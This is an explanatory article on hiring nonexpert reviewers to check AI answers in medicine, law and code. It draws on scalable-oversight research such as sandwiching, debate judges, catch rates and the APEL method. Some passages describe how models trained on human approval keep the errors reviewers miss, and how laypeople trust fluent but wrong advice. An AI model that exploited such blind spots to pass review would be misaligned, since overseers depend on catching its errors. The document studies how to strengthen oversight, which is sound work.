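# Using nonexperts, chosen by track record, to check AI outputs in medicine, law and code

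## What nonexpert reviewers are hired to do, and how to tell whether they help

A nonexpert reviewer is a person without professional credentials in a field whom an organisation pays to judge an AI model's output in that field. This could be advice about a rash, a summary of a lease or a few hundred lines of code. Language models now produce such output far faster than doctors, lawyers and senior programmers can read it, and most people who receive it cannot tell good output from bad. If an organisation can use tests to find people without credentials who can tell the difference, it can check far more output than its specialists could alone.

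### What the judgments are for

AI safety researchers call this kind of checking oversight, and they often call the person who does it a judge. Developers use the judgments in training. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the usual arrangement, in which people state preferences about a model's outputs and the developer uses those preferences to improve the model. A mistake that the judges make consistently therefore ends up in the model. Judgments are also used for evaluation, where reviewers score a sample of outputs so that a developer or buyer knows how often the model is right. Reviewers can also check a single output before anyone acts on it, as programmers do when they read a colleague's change before it goes into the product.

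These uses tolerate different mistakes. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of training labels, and an evaluator who knows the reviewers' error rates can adjust a score to account for them. But if a reviewer misses a wrong dose, correct reviews of other cases don't protect the patient who receives it.

Medicine has too few specialists to check every AI answer. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that more than 230 million people bring health questions to the chatbot each week, in billions of messages. OpenAI's network of about 260 physicians has reviewed about 700,000 example responses in total, less than 0.1% of the number of messages in a single week. OpenAI turns the physicians' comments into scoring rubrics that it can reuse, but no physician sees an ordinary answer before the user does.

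Software companies are also short of review capacity. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) drew on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses at one large company. It found that writing code with AI had added to reviewers' burden, partly because of the number and size of the changes and partly because developers took too little responsibility for the changes they submitted. Developers who used AI to help with review had no less difficulty keeping up. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reported a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review and so has an interest in that result, but the result is consistent with Murphy-Hill's findings.

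### Who counts as a nonexpert

Researchers use the word "nonexpert" for different kinds of people. Some have no training in the field. Others are students of it, who know the vocabulary and can recognise a drug name or a term of art. A good result from a crowd of medical students is therefore evidence about cheap, partly trained reviewers, but not much evidence about the general public. Still others are specialists in another field, such as a physicist reading a legal brief, who is practised at following technical arguments but doesn't know the law. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) used OpenAI staff, who are far from a random sample of the public, as lay judges in their informal trials on questions in theoretical computer science.

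Experimenters can also create nonexperts by limiting people's time. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), participants had five minutes to answer questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words. More time would have solved their problem, but it helps much less when a reviewer has never heard of the drug interaction that makes an answer dangerous.

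Even within one group, individuals differ a great deal. Bowman and colleagues hired five people for each of two tasks. On each task, one person working without the model far outscored the other four, with 84% against 57% on exam questions and 89% against 49% on timed reading. Both top scorers also beat the model's best result. The researchers reasonably left these two out of the results because the experiment needed participants who knew less than the model. An organisation hiring reviewers would want to keep only those two.

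To find such people, the organiser has to mix known-answer items, which are test questions whose correct answers the organiser already has, into the work. A reviewer's track record is their score on known-answer items of the kind they will go on to judge. A high score on general reasoning puzzles therefore doesn't count as a track record for reading discharge summaries, and neither does a long history of approved work on a crowdsourcing site.

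### Four measures, and a reviewer who is worse than the model

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no medical questions and gets 90 right. A reviewer reads each answer and either accepts it or flags it as wrong, with these results:

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Model wrong | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The reviewer's accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right, here 72 plus 6 out of 100, or 78%. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags, here 6 of 10, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags, here 18 of 90, or 20%. The deference baseline, which requires no reviewer, is the accuracy of accepting every answer the model gives, here 90%.

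An organisation that reversed every flagged answer would end up with 78 right answers instead of 90. But the 24 flagged answers contain 6 of the 10 errors, so a specialist who reads only those 24 and judges them correctly raises the total to 96. A random selection of 24 answers would typically contain two or three errors.

In general, if *p* is the model's accuracy, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the reviewer's accuracy is *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*c*. This exceeds *p* only when *c*/*f* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). The catch rate must therefore be more than nine times the false-alarm rate before the reviewer should overrule a model that is right 90% of the time, and more than 49 times for a model that is right 98% of the time. If the reviewer only chooses which answers a specialist reads, *c* need only exceed *f* by enough to justify the reviewer's wages. Even then, a smaller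 share of flagged answers will be errors as models improve. With the same reviewer and a model that is right 99% of the time, the specialist would read 34 flagged answers for every error found, compared with four in the example.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave each of 192 participants four two-choice questions, one on each of contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. They chose the questions so that the model answered exactly three of the four correctly. Working alone, participants scored 55%, barely better than chance. After questioning the model in a chat window, they scored 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its answer. They reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, a catch rate of 37.5%. But their overall score implies that they were wrong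 on about 18% of the questions the model got right, which is their false-alarm rate. The catch rate was therefore about twice the false-alarm rate, and it would have had to be three times as high for participants to match the model's score.

In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had answered wrongly when the researchers first asked but argued for the correct answer during the conversation, so these cases don't show that participants detected an error. Recchia and colleagues credit 40 of the 72 to participants who drew contradictions out of the model or pieced together what it told them. Counting only those 40, the catch rate is closer to 21%.

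*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a larger data set, in which 416 online raters gave judgments on 3,957 questions about matters such as factual accuracy, deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. Committees of three people, working without AI help and deciding by plurality, were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the AI model. On the questions the model got wrong, the committees were right 36.7% of the time. Someone who always knew whether to believe the committee or the model would have been right 78.0% of the time. The researchers had screened out tasks that models already do well, so reviewers would have less room to improve on the model in ordinary use.

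When a reviewer and the AI disagree, nobody always knows which to believe. Shi and colleagues tried many rules for choosing between the human and the AI answer, mostly based on stated or estimated confidence, and on average the rules did slightly worse than simply using the better of the two sources. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, got better results on the narrower job of checking facts in AI outputs, where combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence did better than either alone. A useful catch rate therefore makes better results possible, but whether an organisation can achieve them seems to depend on the task.

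### Sandwiching

Computing any of these measures requires right answers, which for hard questions usually come from specialists. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, designed an experiment around this need in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021). Her starting example was health advice. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, had more information about illness than the average person, but it did not reliably give the best advice it could, and the average person could not tell when it fell short. Cotra proposed placing the model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at the task and one more capable, an arrangement called sandwiching.

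1. Researchers choose a task with no automatic way of scoring success, on which the model outperforms one group and falls short of another. Cotra's examples include short programs, with people who cannot code as the weaker group, and translation, with people who know only one of the two languages and have a dictionary.
2. The weaker group tries to get performance out of the model, or judgments about it, that match what the specialists would produce. They may use other models to explain technical terms, split the problem among many people, or have the model justify itself in simpler language. Cotra also lists training the workers and separating their good judgments from their mistakes.
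3. The specialists stay out until the end. Then they compare the result with their own standard.
4. If the result falls short, the researchers change the method and start again.

Bowman and colleagues later described this as two loops. In the inner loop, the nonexperts work until they are convinced that the model performs well, and specialists then check whether they are right. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the method itself. They want a method that works on the first attempt, because outside the laboratory no specialist will check the work at the end. Their own early experiment, which had encouraging results, relaxed this design. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an existing answer key replaced the specialists.

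John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, commented on Cotra's post that the rule against involving specialists also excludes their data, and Cotra agreed. Hiring by track record breaks this rule, since someone with expertise has to supply the answers to the known-answer items. This doesn't matter for an organisation that has some specialist time and wants to spread it further. But if specialists' answers helped select the reviewers, the reviewers' success is weak evidence about tasks where no specialist knows the answer.

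The experts at the top of the sandwich are also losing their lead over the models. OpenAI had physicians write answers to representative health conversations with unlimited time and internet access, and a separate panel of physicians rated the answers of its GPT-5.5 Instant model higher. On such tasks, a single specialist's opinion is a less reliable standard for judging answers than it was in 2021. Cotra expected this stage to come, and guessed that methods that had worked for several groups at different skill levels would probably keep working a little beyond the level of the best humans, which has yet to be confirmed.

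### Judging as a skill that experiments can measure

Irving and Askell had made the underlying argument two years before Cotra. Many plans for making AI systems do what people want depend on people answering questions well. Machine-learning research cannot establish whether they do, because that is a fact about human psychology, so somebody has to run experiments on people. Irving and Askell were writing mainly about debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. They suspected that the arguments would correct errors if judges were above some level of ability and amplify them if judges were below it. They did not know whether most people are above that level.

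Irving and Askell hoped that work modeled on the Good Judgment Project, Philip Tetlock's study of forecasting, might find unusually good judges, or "superjudges". In Tetlock's study, some amateurs predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals, and continued to do so for years, which luck alone would not explain. They improved with practice and by working in teams. Brief training in probability helped forecasters in general, and the effects were still measurable a year or two later.

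They were cautious about how to select good judges. They proposed comparing a candidate's verdicts with those of other judges, people who had more time, or experts, but warned that good filters might not exist and that a filter could introduce its own biases. Their eventual goal was filters that need no answer key, though they accepted that researchers need one to find out whether a filter works. They also noted that knowing a field may be quite different from judging arguments about it well. They left open whether skill at judging carries over from one field to another and which training helps, with practice, peer review and formal argument-mapping exercises among the candidates. AISI's agenda still lists several questions that grew out of these as unsolved, including whether to give less weight to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

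Their own evidence was two trial debates, which prove very little. In one, the layperson who sat through the whole exchange picked the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question that the honest debater never noticed. Weighing the arguments more carefully would not have corrected that misunderstanding. In the next debate, they let judges ask questions throughout, and every judge identified the truth-teller.

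### Scores or credentials

One camp in the field, in the spirit of Irving and Askell, would choose reviewers by measured performance instead of credentials. They reason that if a person without a medical degree flags wrong medical answers as reliably as a doctor, the degree adds nothing to that job, and that reviewers' scores are enough to tell whether they can.

Wentworth objected that people who lack the knowledge do not know what to ask. He compared the nonexpert and the model to a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract together. The owner knows roughly what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but together they usually write a worse contract than an owner who also knew the law would. Businesses have had centuries to solve this problem and, in his view, have not. He gave an 80% chance that sandwiching has no solution that works across fields without a major conceptual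 advance. Cotra replied that few people had tried to solve it and that nobody yet knew whether the problem was easy or very hard.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, 2026) states this worry more precisely. The paper is about AI systems that do safety research, but the mechanism is general. When developers train a model on human approval, they remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the ones that reviewers miss. A catch rate measured on last year's model will then overstate how well reviewers catch this year's errors, which is a good reason to measure again with each new model. The same problem affects specialists wherever their approval shaped the training, so it is a poor argument for credentials as such.

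Wentworth's point still holds, but only for omissions. A contract that lacks a clause reads as smoothly as a complete one. Irving and Askell conceded that deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice may take detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. A reviewer's score on known-answer items can show whether they catch omissions only if the items contain omissions about as often, and as well hidden, as real work does, and only someone who knows the field can write such items. Where they exist, the score is better evidence than a diploma because it measures the job itself. Without them, a reviewer may catch nine out of ten planted dosage errors and still never notice that the model failed to ask whether the patient was pregnant.

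## Which specialist judgments nonexperts get right without help

An organisation can often predict how well nonexpert reviewers will do a job before it hires any. In published experiments, nonexperts do best when the answer is in the material they are given. They do worse when the likely errors are omissions, or when a profession sets the standard for a good answer. Training could improve a crowd that starts badly, but only if people can learn the judgment from feedback. Hardly any of these experiments selected people by their scores on questions with known answers, so the results mostly describe nonexperts who were not chosen by track record.

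### Whether the answer is in the material

The best-known failure by nonexperts comes from *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023), a set of hard four-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, although they could search the web and typically spent more than half an hour on a question. Rein and colleagues chose these nonexperts for their academic background, not by score. Still, the nonexperts were far more capable than an average crowd, and their general ability and web access helped them very little.

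*GPQA* is close to a worst case for nonexperts, because the specialists who wrote the questions tried to make the answers impossible to look up. The nonexperts also had to answer the questions themselves, which may be harder than checking an answer that comes with reasons. The questions are no easier for nonexperts now that AI models have overtaken the specialists on them.

Crowds have done much better with privacy policies, which are also long, technical and hard for most people to understand. In *Analyzing Privacy Policies at Scale*, Wilson, Schaub and colleagues (2018) showed crowdworkers a website's policy alongside nine questions. Four questions asked whether the website collected contact, financial, location or health information, four asked whether it shared each of these with third parties, and one asked whether users could delete their data. Workers had to select the passages that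 supported their answers. The researchers compared the crowd's answers with those of graduate students in law and public policy.

The researchers accepted a crowd answer only if enough workers agreed on it, and they did not select workers by score. *Corrigendum for "Crowdsourcing Annotations for Websites' Privacy Policies"* gives corrected figures for 194 combinations of a policy and a question. At least 60% of the workers agreed on 182 of these, and their answer matched the students' answer on 168, or 92%. When the researchers required 80% agreement, the crowd matched the students on 135 of 140, or 96%, but 54 of the 194 combinations were left without an answer.

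The crowd had most trouble with questions about sharing data with third parties, and the students had most trouble with one of these, about sharing financial information. The policies themselves are probably unclear on this point, so a reviewer with legal training might not do much better. Wilson and colleagues also cite earlier work in which even experts disagreed about what policies meant. The study doesn't show that crowds can match practising lawyers, since no lawyers took part in the comparison.

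Nonexperts can also rate AI-written legal answers consistently if they have an official answer to compare them with. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers independently rated GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes, using the official answers and the relevant legal documents. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88. Kappa is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. The researchers concluded that reliable rating was possible without specialised legal expertise. There were only two raters, they had designed the test, and nobody had selected them by score. Their agreement also doesn't show that their ratings were correct. Still, the result is consistent with the privacy study.

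An organisation seldom needs a model to answer a question when it already has the official answer, so the finding is more useful for tasks that come with a source document, such as checking a summary of a lease against the lease.

### Errors in what is written and errors in what is missing

Two studies of medical text reached opposite conclusions about crowds. The more favourable one, *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction* (Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty, 2016), compared crowdworkers with medical students on 975 sentences from medical abstracts. Each sentence had two marked terms, such as a drug and a disease, and labellers decided whether it expressed a particular relation between them, such as one treating or causing the other. For each sentence, one student's label cost about $2.00, and labels from fifteen crowdworkers cost $0.66 in total.

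The researchers scored both groups with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of a labeller's positive labels that are right) with recall (the share of true cases the labeller finds). For sentences about causes, the crowd scored 0.907 and the students 0.844, a difference small enough to be due to chance. For treatments, the crowd scored 0.966 and the students 0.912, a statistically significant difference.

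Several features of the design favoured the crowd. The "experts" were third-year medical students, and the study compared a single student with fifteen workers. The researchers reported the crowd's score at the most favourable cut-off and decided the disputed sentences themselves. Using many workers helped a lot in labelling causes. A software classifier trained on one randomly chosen worker's label per sentence scored 0.483, compared with 0.642 when trained on the whole crowd's labels and 0.638 when trained on the students'. The researchers removed careless workers based on how often they disagreed with everyone else, not on their scores on known-answer items.

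The students and crowdworkers also made different mistakes. One sentence mentioned only that a man was the first to describe the relation between haemophilia and a joint disease. Students labelled it as stating that haemophilia causes the joint disease, because they knew that it does. Medical knowledge was sometimes a handicap because the task was to label only what each sentence stated. Crowdworkers more often noticed a real relation in a sentence but attached it to the wrong pair of terms.

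*Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (Yang, Tar and colleagues, 2019) found that experts were clearly better than crowd workers. The labellers had to read abstracts of clinical trials and highlight every passage that described the patients, treatments or outcomes. The crowd labels came from an existing collection, so Yang and colleagues could not select workers by score. They paid five people with advanced medical training to label the treatments again in two sets of 1,000 abstracts, one chosen at random and the other containing the sentences they predicted would be hardest for a crowd. They then trained the same software on each group's labels and tested it against a separate set that medical experts had labelled.

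| Training labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random abstracts, crowd | 79% | 49% | 61% |
| Random abstracts, experts | 71% | 63% | 67% |
| Hardest abstracts, crowd | 84% | 45% | 58% |
| Hardest abstracts, experts | 68% | 65% | 67% |

The software trained on crowd labels was usually right when it marked a passage, but it missed more than half of the passages it should have marked. Its disadvantage in recall grew from 14 points on random abstracts to 20 on the hardest. The hard sentences tended to have complicated structure and a lot of jargon, such as unexplained abbreviations for diseases and drugs. An easy one stated that the researchers had studied 80 patients. Training on crowd labels for all of the roughly 5,000 abstracts produced an F1 of 65%, slightly below the result of training on 1,000 expert-labelled abstracts.

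Yang and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Dumitrache and colleagues because their own experts already had advanced medical degrees and their task was harder. The form of the task probably matters too. In the relation study, somebody had already marked the two terms, and workers only had to judge them. In the trial study, workers had to find each treatment themselves, and a person who doesn't recognise an abbreviation as a drug will miss it.

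Agreement among workers is a poor sign of this, because they can all miss the same thing. In the trial abstracts, agreement correlated only weakly (0.30 to 0.34) with how difficult a sentence was. An organiser can still split a job by difficulty. When Yang and colleagues used expert labels for the 1,000 hardest abstracts and crowd labels for the rest, F1 rose from 65% to 70%. Using expert labels for 1,000 random abstracts instead raised it to 68%.

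A careful nonexpert with the case record could probably catch an invented fact in an AI legal answer, but not a missing legal condition. *LegalScope* (2026) examined AI answers about real cases and found both kinds of error. The answers were fluent and cited plausible rules, but their conclusions relied on rules that were too broad, left out a condition or used facts that were not in the case. In one dispute over whether to allow a second appraisal, models supported the refusal with details of the first appraisal that did not appear in the record.

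### Advice with nothing to check it against

People who ask an AI model for medical or legal advice usually have to judge the answer by its text alone. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested how well the public judges medical answers this way. They had GPT-3 answer 150 questions from an online health service, and four physicians rated the answers. The researchers used 30 GPT-3 answers that the physicians considered accurate, 30 that they considered low in accuracy, and 30 answers written by doctors. Each of 96 participants read ten of these answers without knowing who had written them, and said whether each was valid.

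Participants rejected 13% of the inaccurate AI answers as "not valid" and 5% of the accurate ones. A specialist who read only the rejected answers would miss about seven of every eight inaccurate ones. Participants rejected 19% of the doctors' answers, a higher rate than for the inaccurate AI answers. They also found the doctors' answers harder to understand, so they may have been judging clarity. The researchers screened participants but did not select them by score.

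The true catch rate may be somewhat higher than 13%. An answer counted as inaccurate if most of the physicians rated it "maybe" or worse, so some of these answers were doubtful rather than plainly wrong. The physicians also knew that an AI model had written the answers. In a follow-up test, physicians who knew the source rated AI answers below doctors' answers, while those who did not rated the two about equally.

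Newer models may be harder still to judge, because their answers differ less on the surface. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 to 30 patients' questions from an online forum. Five physicians rated ChatGPT's answers best for accuracy and completeness and least likely to cause harm. Ten laypeople, not selected by score, rated the three models about equally. They rated how useful, clear and trustworthy the answers were, not how accurate, so the study doesn't show how often laypeople catch errors. But laypeople found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. An organisation that judged those answers by ease of reading would have tended to prefer the worse ones. For Gemini, lay trust rose with physicians' ratings of accuracy. With so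 few raters, neither pattern is firm.

Crowds also struggle to diagnose from written cases. *Applications of crowdsourcing in health* (Wazny, 2018) describes an experiment in which workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, could diagnose only the easy cases. Workers on oDesk, a freelance marketplace, also diagnosed the easy cases but were more cautious about complicated ones, and some refused to give a diagnosis. Letting a crowd decline cases is safer than making it always answer, provided the organiser sends the declined cases to somebody who can judge them.

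The evidence on legal advice is thinner. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) asked laypeople in the UK how confident they would feel acting on advice about traffic, planning and property law. Lawyers had written half the advice each person saw, and ChatGPT-4o the other half. When participants did not know the source, they rated ChatGPT's advice 7.23 on average on a nine-point scale and the lawyers' advice 6.74. In a second experiment, 78 new participants showed a smaller preference in the same direction, 7.08 against 6.82. When the researchers labelled the source, the difference nearly disappeared. The researchers checked that participants were paying attention but did not select them by score.

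No lawyer graded ChatGPT's advice, so these results can't show how often participants accepted bad advice. But one case shows why a nonexpert would struggle to spot it. A householder wanted to build a metal fence, and the council had insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT advised the householder to comply and cited two acts of Parliament. The lawyer explained that a fence within the legal height limits needs no planning permission, and that rules about colour or material apply only in special cases such as conservation areas. A layperson would be unlikely to notice that ChatGPT's answer left out the height rule.

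### Whose standard decides

In medicine and law, a nonexpert who disagrees with the specialists is usually wrong, but this is less clear when they disagree about how an answer will affect its reader. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) studied 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. Three communication experts and a group of crowdworkers rated the support on 21 qualities, such as whether it showed understanding or dismissed the person's feelings. The researchers did not select the crowdworkers by score.

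The experts agreed with one another at a median kappa of 0.58, and the crowd agreed with the experts at a median of 0.33. The crowd gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 qualities. It agreed with the experts somewhat more where the behaviour was easy to see. Kappa was 0.43 on whether the supporter encouraged the other person to say more, and 0.12 on whether the supporter dismissed that person's feelings. In one conversation the supporter replied that "we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated a personal misfortune as something everyone goes through. One of four crowdworkers agreed, and another thought it validated the person's emotions.

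The workers who rated one of the four sets of conversations had an hour of training, but they still agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with one another. Averaging several workers' ratings did not close the gap either, as one would expect if the workers share a generous idea of what counts as support.

However, the people who had asked for support sometimes agreed more with the crowd than with the experts. In one set of conversations, their ratings were closer to the crowd's on six of the nine qualities, with a median kappa of 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts. Kumar and colleagues warn that the crowd and the people who asked for support may have agreed only because both were too polite. Even so, an organisation should decide what it wants to know before it chooses reviewers. Ordinary people are a reasonable source on whether customers will feel understood, but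 this study is a strong reason not to use an untrained crowd to judge whether a counselling chatbot follows good professional practice.

### Whether feedback can teach the judgment

A crowd that judges poorly at first may improve with practice. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) summarises two classic accounts of when people develop good judgment. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that experts' intuitions are reliable if the cases follow regular patterns and the experts have had long practice with feedback. James Shanteau, who studied expert decision-making, argued that experts do best when a problem can be broken into parts, answers can be checked against a standard and feedback is regular.

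Goldfarb and colleagues use this research to argue that crowds can't reliably judge whether health advice is clinically appropriate. They say a novice may look at an answer's tone or length, while a clinician checks whether it reflects how urgent the problem is. The findings on lay ratings of medical answers support this. But their own experiments compare experts with AI judges, not crowds, and their company has an interest in the conclusion because it builds evaluations based on expert judgment.

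The same research gives some reason to hope that people without credentials can learn narrower judgments. An organiser can give reviewers regular feedback by telling them, after each item with a known answer, whether they were right and why. This seems most likely to work for errors that recur often, such as a dose in the wrong units. It will work less well for rare errors, because a reviewer may check hundreds of items without seeing one.

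Feedback also requires specialists who agree on the right answer, and they often don't. When two practising Chinese lawyers scored the same 280 AI answers for *LegalScope*, their agreement was 0.68 on whether the citations were relevant, but only 0.56 on whether the argument was valid and on whether the answer had identified the conditions that mattered in the case. With this much disagreement, a nonexpert who is marked wrong may be learning only the opinion of the lawyer who wrote the answer key.

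Selecting people by score could also improve on these results, but the evidence is sparse. In the studies of medical images that Wazny reviews, players who had to reach 99% accuracy in a training game later identified malaria-infected cells with 99% accuracy, but high-performing workers selected for an eye-disease task still called most healthy eyes abnormal. None of the experiments described here tested a selected crowd on written medical or legal advice. Selection can find people who read more carefully or happen to know the subject, but it can't help catch a missing rule that nobody in the pool has heard of.

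### Sorting the work before hiring

One AI output usually calls for several kinds of judgment, so an organiser should sort individual questions rather than whole documents. For a lease summary, a nonexpert can check the rent and the notice period against the lease. A lawyer should judge whether a clause is enforceable, because that depends on law that is not in the lease, unless the organiser can rewrite the question so that a nonexpert can answer it. None of these experiments involved code, but the same reasoning suggests that nonexperts could check whether a program produces the expected result on an example, and would probably not notice a missing security check.

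For each question, the organiser can first ask a specialist to point to the words that settle it. A crowd is worth trying if the specialist can do this, but will probably fail without help if the specialist relies on something outside the text. The verdicts below apply to people working without help, and none of the studies in the table chose its nonexperts by their scores on questions with known answers.

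| Type of task | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a factual question from a supplied document | Crowds matched law and policy students on 96% of privacy questions when 80% of workers agreed (Wilson and colleagues, corrected figures) | Suitable, if someone else handles the questions on which workers disagree |
| Comparing an AI answer with an official answer | Two researchers rated legal answers with a kappa of 0.88 (*Beyond Case Law*) | Promising, but untested with crowds |
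| Deciding whether a sentence states a relation between two marked terms | Fifteen workers matched or beat one medical student (Dumitrache and colleagues) | Suitable with about ten or more people per sentence |
| Finding every relevant passage in technical text | Software trained on crowd labels missed more than half of the treatments (Yang and colleagues) | Suitable for easy text only |
| Answering advanced science questions with web search | Skilled nonexperts scored 34% and specialists 65% (*GPQA*) | Unsuitable |
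| Judging medical advice with no reference answer | Catch rate of about 13% and false-alarm rate of about 5% (Shekar and colleagues) | Unsuitable |
| Judging legal advice with no reference answer | Laypeople preferred AI advice to lawyers' advice, but nobody measured its accuracy (Schneiders and colleagues) | Probably unsuitable |
| Judging empathy by professional standards | Median kappa of 0.33 with experts, and ratings that were too generous (Kumar and colleagues) | Unsuitable |
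| Judging whether support will make people feel understood | Crowds were closer than experts to the people seeking support on six of nine qualities (Kumar and colleagues) | Possibly suitable |

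## Turning a specialist question into one a nonexpert can answer

When nonexperts answer a question badly, an organiser can sometimes rewrite it so that they can answer it from what they read or see. Designing the new question and interpreting the replies still takes specialist knowledge. Researchers have asked people what a program should produce, which features a picture shows, whether a source supports a single claim, and whether one particular answer is wrong. Every rewrite drops part of the original question, so the organiser also has to know which errors the new question can't detect.

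### Judging code by what it does

Someone who can't read a program can often say what it should produce. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) uses this to find correct queries in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, with a method called APEL. One of its examples asks for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A plausible query lists the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, and returns the names on both lists. If Alice Jones has only a dog and Alice Smith has only a cat, this query wrongly returns "Alice". Even an expert could miss the mistake in the code, but a nonprogrammer who sees a small table with these two students can tell that "Alice" doesn't belong in the answer.

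The method works as follows.

1. A language model writes many candidate queries for the same question. Zhong and colleagues used Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. They grouped queries that behaved alike and kept the 16 most frequent groups. A group's frequency gave its starting probability of being right.
2. Software generates large random databases and looks for one on which the likeliest candidates give different results. It then deletes rows, trying to keep the disagreement, until a person can read what is left. The limit was 30 rows.
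3. The software runs the candidates on this small database. The reviewer sees the question, the database and up to six different results, and picks the correct one or "none of the above". The reviewer never sees any code.
4. The software raises the probability of the candidates that produced the chosen result and lowers the others. It doesn't eliminate any, because reviewers make mistakes.
5. The software repeats this with new databases, asking each reviewer up to three questions, and finally accepts the most probable query.

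The fourth step uses Bayes' rule. Suppose query A starts with a probability of 60% and query B with 40%, and reviewers pick the right one of two results 80% of the time. If a reviewer picks B's result, the probability of B rises to 0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2), or 73%. If a second reviewer independently picks the same result, the probability rises to 91%.

Zhong and colleagues tested APEL on 240 questions with 11 university students from outside computer science who had never used SQL. About 2.5 students worked on each question, and the databases they saw had eight rows on average. The students picked the right result 72% of the time. APEL combined their choices with one another and with Codex's own estimates, and its final queries were right 75% of the time. The deference baseline, always accepting the query Codex rated most likely, would have scored 59%. The database experts who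 originally wrote queries for these questions also scored 75%.

| Difficulty of the query | Codex alone | Students using APEL | Original experts | Correct query among the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 83% | 93% | 91% |
| Medium | 65% | 80% | 78% | 91% |
| Hard | 43% | 73% | 63% | 92% |
| Extra hard | 36% | 47% | 50% | 69% |
| All | 59% | 75% | 75% | 88% |

The comparison with experts somewhat favors the students, because the experts wrote their queries without a list of candidates. To create the answer key, two of the researchers worked through the questions with APEL themselves and corrected the experts' queries in 61 of the 240 cases, so the key may contain some errors that the method misses. However, they kept the original query whenever a question was ambiguous, and the corresponding author of the original dataset accepted the corrections. Many of the experts' errors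 were real. One query meant to find the youngest person returned a single name even if several people were equally young. Another, meant to list every singer with their number of concerts, left out singers who had given none.

Reviewers can choose only among the queries the model wrote, and for 12% of the questions none of these candidates was right. Newer models should write better candidates, but they also raise the baseline accuracy of simply deferring to the model. The students gained most on hard queries, where Codex was weak but the students could still follow the question. Some complained that the work was boring, or that they had to add numbers such as 170,115 and 50,456 in their heads.

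Nobody selected these students by track record, although the software gave less weight to students who often disagreed with the others and with Codex. An organiser could easily add items with known answers, since a query known to be right gives the correct result for any database.

Finding an input on which candidate programs disagree is now an established technique, and *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) treats it as prior work. The choice of question also matters. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o-mini's programs were correct 75% of the time after four two-way questions chosen for how much each answer was expected to reveal, compared with 63% when a baseline method chose the questions.

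TiCoder shows users a test case, and they say whether it matches what they want. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) describes a more demanding variant in which users who reject a test also supply the right output. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports a study in which 15 developers correctly evaluated AI-written code about twice as often with TiCoder as without it. They were professionals, so the result supports the method but is little evidence of how well it works for people who can't program.

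*Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool, Socrates, whose questions use descriptions of behaviour instead of specific inputs. Suppose Alice wants to blur every face in her photos except her own and gives one edited photo as an example. A program that blurs everyone who isn't smiling might fit that example equally well. To tell these programs apart, Socrates describes an imaginary photo of Alice, a smiling stranger and an unsmiling one, and the user says whose faces should stay clear. Users answered such questions 38% more accurately than those from earlier methods, which had them label examples. Socrates found the intended program in every test, while earlier methods failed on up to 36% of them.

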